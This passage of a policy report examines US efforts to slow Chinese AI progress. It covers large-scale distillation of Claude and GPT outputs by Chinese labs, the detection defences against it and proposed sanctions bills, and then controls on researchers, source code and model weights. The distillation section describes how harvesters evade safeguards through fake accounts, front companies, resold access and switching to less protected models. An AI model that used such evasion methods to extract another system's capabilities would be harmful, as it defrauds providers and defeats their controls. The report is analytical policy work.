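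The total is far larger than Lambert's million prompts, since Alibaba alone made 150 times that many requests. But many of the requests probably never became training examples. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One task for an AI agent can also take dozens of exchanges.

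Anthropic argued in February that distilling at scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for controlling them. The illustration supports only part of this argument. A single pass over 2 × 10^11 tokens would take about 0.6% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, so a company with enough compute for the pretraining could also do this step. A chip shortage does hinder the pretraining before distillation and the reinforcement learning after it.

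### The accusations and the denials

In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the same committee in April, quoted the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. It said it had traced the activity through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

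The September report also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, some people judged Claude's answers believing they were Kimi's.

American officials have made similar charges. In an April memo, the White House accused groups in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese start-up. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the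 Chinese government was probably aware. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

The charge against Kimi K3 is more specific but weaker. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). Moonshot denied that it had built K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations (Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). Lambert thinks that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models. The report mentions Fable as a target only for Z.ai, which gave up. Moonshot may still have distilled Opus, since Anthropic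 had counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February, five months before K3 appeared.

The accusers have money at stake. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* points out that Chinese companies give away open-weight models that undercut American ones on price, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls. Outsiders also cannot check the evidence, which is in the accusers' own logs. But Anthropic's claims are detailed enough that it would be embarrassed if they were wrong, and three American companies and several agencies have reported the same practice.

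Better evidence comes from a Reuters review, published in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used plans written by GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents. Reuters also found companies building software to automate the work and hiring specialists to prepare the data. The Chinese government encourages distillation for industrial uses, although it does not tell companies in its documents to distil American models.

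These documents were written quite openly by people who had no reason to help Anthropic. They show that training on the outputs of American models is common. They reveal much less about the flagship models, because the published cases mostly involve small student models and teacher models that were no longer the best available.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used distillation. One army unit would not give classified material to a foreign model, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model for use inside military networks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the unit did not need a frontier model.

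American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

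### How much it adds

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead in July and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By the lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, an extra six to nine months corresponds to a four- to eightfold difference in effective compute. That is large but not absurd, since single post-training techniques have produced gains of about that size. However, the estimate is one executive's remark at a conference, made while his company was lobbying.

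A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner concluded in April that public information does not show how much distillation contributes, but thought it unlikely to be the main factor.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance, and dismisses the early DeepSeek campaign, with its 150,000 exchanges, as too small to matter. That is probably right, but Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is 80 times as high, for two weeks alone. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models are now good enough to be teachers. If so, Chinese developers could replace some of the Claude and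 GPT outputs they train on with outputs from one another's models.

Chinese laboratories also do much original work. Fedasiuk attributes the success of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and cites Moonshot's work on making many agents cooperate as home-grown. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House committee in April, described distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute, alongside techniques like 4-bit arithmetic. Much of V3's low cost came from its mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek could not have obtained by training on ChatGPT's answers.

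The April White House memo concedes that distilled models do not match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit that pattern, with near-parity on public tests and a wide gap on private ones, but training on questions that resemble the public tests would produce the same pattern. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the memo's generalisation, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. A distilled model can in principle surpass the original, because reinforcement learning rewards it for solving the problem, not for imitating the original.

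The effect of stopping distillation therefore depends largely on what Chinese developers would do without it. The Zyphra essay suggests that they distil because it is far cheaper and easier than paying experts to write examples, and that China has plenty of experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent laboratories most, since large companies have their own data. This fits reports that tighter defences have helped to delay new GLM and Kimi models. It also suggests that stopping distillation would set Chinese developers back by months, and that the effect would fade as a Chinese data industry grew.

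### Defences

American companies can make distillation harder without any new law. They look for accounts that send large numbers of similar requests, trace groups of accounts to one organisation, and ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share what they find. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts linked to distillation each week. Claude also gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still a fair amount.

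Toner warns that strict detection will also catch legitimate customers. A determined developer can get around these measures by buying answers from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or by setting up its own front company to resell access, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. One company's defences may also just push developers to less protected models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

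### Bills and sanctions

Congress has to decide which conduct to punish, because much distillation is ordinary business. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics routinely learn from commercial models. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* calls this a legal route that American developers lack with GPT and Claude, whose terms prohibit equivalent use. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal. Fedasiuk adds that nobody could enforce a ban, since any customer can turn saved answers into training data, and recommends punishing the fraudulent use of fake identities and stolen payment details.

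The main proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities from American models, and consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

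The same report sets out the objections to the bill, which relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect widen a federal offence by editing its website. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also object to a planned public list of offenders that could be based on the accusing companies' word, and want a published summary of the evidence for each name. According to a White House memo, existing statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets cannot deal with distillation on this scale, but Fedasiuk thinks Washington already has the powers it needs.

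The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. It will lapse if this Congress ends in January without passing it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a milder, bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation.

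The administration has so far threatened more action than it has taken. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The House China committee had already asked for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to be considered for the Entity List. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements like Bessent's.

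Adding a developer to the Entity List might not change much. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Z.ai since January 2025, and Anthropic accuses both of training on its models' outputs. Chinese developers already need licences for advanced chips, and Anthropic already refuses to sell to them. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listing would not automatically cover subsidiaries. Sanctions under the 1977 law could go further by cutting a company off from American banks and customers. That would hurt a developer that earns money abroad much more than one that sells mainly in China.

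## Controls on people and know-how

Distillation gives a Chinese developer an American model's answers, but not the methods used to train it. Engineers write some of this know-how down in code and documents and carry the rest in their heads, so it can cross a border when one of them changes jobs. American export rules do little to stop that. Proposals to change this would limit whom AI companies may employ, what foreign staff may see and whom Americans may work for.

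### What secret methods are worth

A method that triples algorithmic efficiency helps a developer as much as tripling its chips. If a government cuts that developer's chip supply to a third and such a method then leaks to it, the two effects cancel out.

The lag formula, L = ln R / ln g, gives a follower's lag in years, where R is the leader's advantage in effective compute and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If both use the same methods and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind. If the leader keeps its last year of improvements secret, and those improvements tripled what it gets out of each operation, the follower's total disadvantage is 10 × 3 = 30. Its lag is then ln 30 / ln 15 = 1.26 years, or 15 months, so secrecy adds about five months.

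| Leader's secret advantage in methods | Months it adds to the lag | Total lag with a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 1.7 times (half a year of progress) | 2 | 13 |
| 3 times (one year) | 5 | 15 |
| 10 times | 10 | 20 |
| 100 times | 20 | 31 |

A year's lead in methods adds only five months because the follower can make up for old methods with the extra compute it acquires in the meantime.

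Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimated that secret methods could soon be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, which by the table would add 10 to 20 months. Chip controls, by comparison, raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. (AI Futures Project later estimated 60%.) He complained that Washington's chip controls imposed large costs on American investors while companies leaked methods worth as much. Because the leading companies do nearly all the important work and no longer publish most of it, he expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless others stole their methods.

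In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that theft could save a rival years of work. They add that a stolen method can be more valuable than a stolen model, because a developer can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. But they take no position on which methods companies should keep secret. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force, gave a similar warning in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

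Secrecy is probably worth less than a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues found that about half of the efficiency gain they measured among major developers was shared progress. If the same is true at the frontier, a year's lead in methods is worth about a 1.7-fold increase in compute, or two to three months. A follower short of chips also gains less from methods that work best at large scale, such as the Transformer. Aschenbrenner expected the companies' work on reinforcement learning to be one of the great secrets. But OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 and published its method four months later. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Vetting OpenAI's staff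 could not have hidden this idea, because it was visible in the product.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues more generally that leads in AI vanish within months, so they cannot justify lasting sacrifices. The paper disputes the claim that countries must drop safety rules to win a race, but its point would apply to secrecy as well. The lag formula suggests, however, that a lead of a few months can last as long as the leader keeps finding new methods and keeps them secret, though companies would have to bear the burden of secrecy for just as long. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions another premise of Aschenbrenner's essay, that AI able to do most human knowledge work would arrive by 2027. If it takes longer, a few months' lead is less likely to be decisive.

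### How know-how travels

Much AI know-how reaches China legally, through hiring. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. Other researchers return to China after studying abroad, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Foreign companies have also trained people inside China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and Tang Xiaoou, who ran a group there, later co-founded SenseTime.

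But return migration explains only part of China's progress. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Restricting Chinese researchers' careers in the United States would not affect those who never left China.

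Conferences and conversation are harder to police than hiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security, who worried more about people than about hacking. The experts were especially concerned that employees would give secrets away unintentionally, in a talk or over a drink. The researchers explain that this is hard to prevent because a very valuable idea can be short. Nobody can memorise a whole training system, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but an employee could explain the central idea of the Transformer in one phone call. Protecting a few important files is therefore not enough. The experts also thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could feasibly learn secrets from a former employee.

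Some know-how is also stolen. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes both cases in a report on Humans First, an advocacy group that considers foreign nationals' access to AI companies a threat to national security. Clayton cited the recorder as evidence of how far people will go, but did not say that a government was behind it.

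Companies are responding by hiring counterintelligence staff. Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

### Tacit knowledge

Some know-how is hard to steal because nobody has put it into words. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and cannot teach through written instructions.

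The classic study of why tacit knowledge matters for security is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. American weapons designers told them that judging whether a new design would work took experience as well as equations and computer codes, and that they had gained much of this experience by working beside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. These suggested that a blueprint was not enough to copy a bomb, because the countries that came after the United States would otherwise have been much faster. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had gone from opening to test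 in a little over two years. British scientists had worked there, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every designer retired without training a successor, later generations would partly have to invent the weapon again.

A shortage of plutonium also slowed the Soviets, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training method is useful only to a developer with enough compute, data and skilled engineers to apply it.

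Nobody has measured how much AI know-how is tacit. Much of it seems learnable from publications, since developers have reproduced published methods quickly. Managing a very large training run may depend more on experience, for example in recognising early that the run is going wrong or in guessing which results from small experiments will hold at scale. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend chips, despite help from Huawei's engineers, suggests that skill with one kind of hardware does not transfer easily to another.

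If the important knowledge is tacit, controls on people make sense, because a rival that cannot hire the experts will struggle to use their documents. However, China's many engineers would acquire the same knowledge through practice, which controls could not prevent. If the important knowledge consists of short ideas, one person can pass them to a rival, so controls have to reach everyone who knows them.

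### Deemed exports and published research

The US deemed export rule already treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A release can be a spoken explanation or a look at a document, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*.

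BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, such as refugees. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts, not the place of birth. In an example from BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, BIS treats an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom as British. The table applies these rules to an employee who learns a company's unpublished method for producing ricin, a poison on the control list.

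| Employee | The release counts as an export to | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen | Nowhere | No |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Nowhere | No |
| Indian citizen with UK permanent residence | United Kingdom | Usually no |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | Yes |

The deemed export rule applies only to technology that BIS controls for the country in question. The control list has no entry for general methods of training language models, so an American company can normally explain its training recipe to a Chinese employee in San Francisco without a licence. When BIS issued its 2022 chip rules, it also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements.

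The rule does affect AI companies when a model produces controlled information. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies need biologists for these tests, and many of the best are foreign. If a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, showing the answer to a foreign colleague may be an export. Separate rules for military technology require permission for most such releases to foreign colleagues of any nationality. A licence can take a month or more, but companies try to finish the tests within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such testing.

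#### The exclusion for fundamental research

Universities mostly avoid deemed export licences because fundamental research is excluded. Published information is generally outside the EAR, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* extend this to research that its authors intend to publish, even if no journal accepts it. The exclusion offers little to the leading AI companies, which keep their best methods secret. If BIS put training methods on the control list, a company could still publish a method, making it available in China, but would need a licence to explain an unpublished one to a Chinese employee.

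In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on export controls covering AI, quantum computing, genetic engineering and other emerging fields. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* reported that Stanford, Harvard and MIT refused export-controlled work as a matter of policy, because they wanted every student to be able to take part. Controls on AI would therefore have cut those universities off from much joint research with companies. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, countered that controls could help the United States keep a lead in technologies that others find hard to copy. In 2020 BIS adopted a much narrower control, on software that analyses satellite images.

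### What Americans may do abroad

The EAR also restrict what "US persons" may do, wherever they are and even if no American product is involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. For a long time these rules dealt mainly with weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues note that US persons may not provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the production of biological weapons, and that the wording is broad enough to worry researchers who test AI models for this danger.

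In October 2022 BIS extended the approach to chipmaking by requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The equipment makers Lam Research and KLA immediately withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and many of them had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, eventually gave up his citizenship. A year later BIS eased the rule for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

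The ban did not stop Chinese factories from improving. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using a seven-nanometre process, more advanced than any SMIC had used in volume before. The ban probably slowed the work, since foreign engineers install and maintain the machines, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the equipment controls, which began the same week. The ban does show that a US-person rule can remove experienced people from an industry within days. Their replacements may take months or years to learn the job, depending on how much of the knowledge is tacit.

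No similar rule stops an American from joining a Chinese company to train language models. A licence requirement for such work would also cover Chinese researchers with US permanent residence, whom the deemed export rule exempts. But they could avoid the requirement by giving up their permanent residence, as Yin gave up citizenship.

### Proposals

The ENFORCE Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in 2024, would have let BIS require licences for exporting AI systems that endanger national security. It would also have allowed controls on US persons, such as mandatory security checks before an American laboratory worked with one linked to the Chinese military. *AI Export Controls*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, criticises the bill's definition of a covered system, which included any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to be dangerous.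 That might include face-recognition software that banks use to identify customers. The think tank also expected that universities would need licences before foreign students could use chips, models and cloud services, and cited official figures showing that foreign students earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science in 2021. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed much broader controls in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which has not become law, would ban the import and export of AI technology between the two countries, forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, and forbid investment in Chinese AI. Critics pointed out that the import ban could make it a crime to download an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The research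 ban would cover joint laboratories and co-written papers, which existing rules mostly don't restrict because the results are public. Americans would therefore lose access to Chinese research, without any added protection for what American companies already keep secret.

The administration has considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, according to a report in The Information, a technology news site, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials reportedly raised the idea before an executive order in June 2026 and dropped it after companies objected. That month the Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own staff, could use its newest models. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, concluded that applying such a rule to every company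 might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. That overstates the legal position, since companies can apply for licences. But each application covers one person, who cannot do the controlled work while waiting, so a company that had to apply for hundreds of employees would be in serious difficulty.

#### Vetting by level of access

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who wrote the Just Security article, would rather screen staff at three levels, according to what they can access. Defence contractors and chip companies already do this under technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS guidance says such plans should cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For AI companies, Khawam and Schnabel would add a log of employees' prompts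 to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file.

| What the employee can reach | Screening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous capabilities | Also travel, business ties and continuing contacts with countries of concern |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | Also foreign influence and financial problems, with continuous checks |

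This approach covers conduct as well as nationality, which the OpenAI case suggests is sensible. Alfozan, the engineer in that case, is a Saudi citizen but also a permanent resident of the United States, so a ban based on the deemed export rule would not have covered Alfozan. Continuous checks might have, although someone with no suspicious contacts could still pass them.

State law can make it harder for companies to vet job candidates. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must disclose what the inquiry covers and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive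 part of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers companies help with vetting.

Their plan does not settle which training methods to protect. Its top level covers people who can move the weights, but the people who know a valuable method may work elsewhere in the company. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, though thousands had access in 2024, so a company could restrict the details to those few and monitor them closely. Trading firms are an encouraging example because they keep their secrets, even though people in the industry told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage.

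Protection against a determined government would cost far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures against disloyal insiders that a normal company could still manage. The fourth and fifth are for attackers like the leading intelligence services. At the fourth level the attacker may spend $10 million and put 100 specialists on one operation for a year, and at the fifth the budget is $1 billion. To resist such attackers, a company might need shielded rooms, government-grade vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because weights can stay on a few secure servers while ideas come up in everybody's conversations.

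### The cost of losing researchers

Foreigners do much of the work that these controls would protect. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. They also cite MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions.

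The 70% figure includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom a ban on foreign persons would not normally cover, and AI companies do not publish their own numbers. The 72% figure can only describe a select group, because Chinese developers employ large numbers of Chinese graduates at home. Even so, a ban that drove out part of this group would hurt, and some of those who left would probably join the companies it was meant to hold back. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, names the loss of Chinese researchers as one way the administration could squander the American lead.

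Aschenbrenner replies to worries about friction that American companies would be better off working at 90% of their speed and keeping their lead than working at full speed and losing it. The lag formula can test this. Suppose secrecy preserves a one-year lead in methods, worth five months, and slows American work on methods by a fraction s. The companies then lose s × 5 months of progress each year, so the accumulated loss equals the gain after 1/s years. With a 10% slowdown that takes ten years, so Aschenbrenner's argument holds, but with a 50% slowdown it takes only two.

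AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold. If the same relation applies to losses, a rough calculation suggests that a company that lost 70% of its top researchers would work about 43% more slowly, and the gain would last a little over two years. This is an extreme case, since no proposal would remove everyone born or educated abroad. The calculation also assumes that the departing researchers take no know-how with them. If they joined Chinese laboratories, the lead in methods could disappear much sooner. Vetting a few dozen people for each secret should slow a company by far less than 10%, so the formula gives a much better result for narrow controls than for general ones.

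### China's restrictions on its own experts

China has already imposed the kind of controls that the United States is debating. In August 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Since early 2026 it has also required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. For years such rules had applied mainly to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. According to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, officials began telling some executives in September that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

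New Chinese exit rules took effect on 15 September. Officials may now stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Officials had grown more worried after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

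These restrictions may keep some secrets in China, but they also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough for officials to notice. Such departures, a possibility The Business Times raises, would benefit the United States as long as American companies could still hire the engineers. A general ban on foreign staff would send some Chinese researchers home, where the government might not let them leave again.

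## Controls on source code and model weights

A company's source code records how it trained a model, and the weights are what the training produced. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model without hiring its developers or paying for its training. American export rules do little to restrict either. In November 2026 BIS deleted the only entry for AI model weights it had ever put on the control list. The government has used export controls to stop foreigners from using particular models only once, in June 2026, and it withdrew the order after 18 days.

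### Code, weights and access

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read and change, in a language such as C. Software then translates it into object code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, which people can hardly read. A model's weights are a long list of numbers (1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's V4-Pro) that a fairly short program loads and multiplies. A customer who only has access to a running model gets none of these files, but sends prompts to the developer's data centre and receives text back.

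The rules also separate sending something abroad from showing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which can be a deemed export.

| What the recipient gets | Sent abroad | Released to a foreign person in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code | Export | Not a deemed export |
| Model weights | Export | Probably a deemed export |
| Answers from a running model | Not an export on BIS's traditional view; disputed since June 2026 | Same dispute |

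An export needs a licence only if BIS controls the item for that destination or restricts the recipient. No entry on the control list covers ordinary code for training language models, so an American company can normally send its own training code to a partner in Shanghai without a licence. It would need one to send the same code to Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

The weights row is marked "probably" because the legal classification of weights is unsettled. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, but not object code. If weights count as technology, an American company that lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa copy them is exporting to China. If they are closer to object code, it is not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats weights as technology because they and the model's architecture together make up the complete working model.

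### The exclusion for published material

The EAR do not apply to published software or technology. Under section 734.7, an item counts as published once anyone can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it, for example from an open website. A model whose weights anyone may download and share meets that test, but one whose licence forbids users to share the weights might not.

An American company could need permission to send its weights to one customer in Beijing but not to publish them for everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this leaves most open AI development outside the controls. Published weights are excluded because a licence cannot keep public material from anyone, and because requiring permission to publish raises a free-speech problem that American courts take seriously.

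BIS can narrow the exclusion by changing its rules. It has already done so for some encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make a gun.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American intelligence agencies did not want foreigners to use encryption the agencies could not break. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher took about eight days to find one such key, from the export version of Netscape's web browser, by trying combinations on borrowed computers.

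Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. The following year President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence for source code posted online but exempted printed copies. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. It reached this conclusion because officials had no clear criteria or firm deadline for a final decision, and courts could not review what they decided.

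This opinion is not a precedent, though people often cite it as the ruling that established that code is speech. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before that panel ruled, and the case went back to the lower court.

Officials told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that a textbook chapter containing encryption code could leave the country on paper but would need a licence in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because the export rules had changed, the court sent the case back without striking them down. It said a judge should weigh what the code does, including any threat to national security. The ruling binds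 federal courts in only four states, and these do not include California, where most leading AI companies are based.

In January 2000, the United States began letting companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after sending the government a copy or its web address. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, so the old rules had mainly caused American firms to lose customers.

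#### How far the comparison holds

Model weights, like encryption code, can be copied perfectly and cannot be recalled once published. Export controls on encryption protected nothing because foreign encryption was as good as American encryption. Chinese open-weight models, however, were four to eight months behind the American frontier in most 2026 tests, so a control on American weights could still protect that lead.

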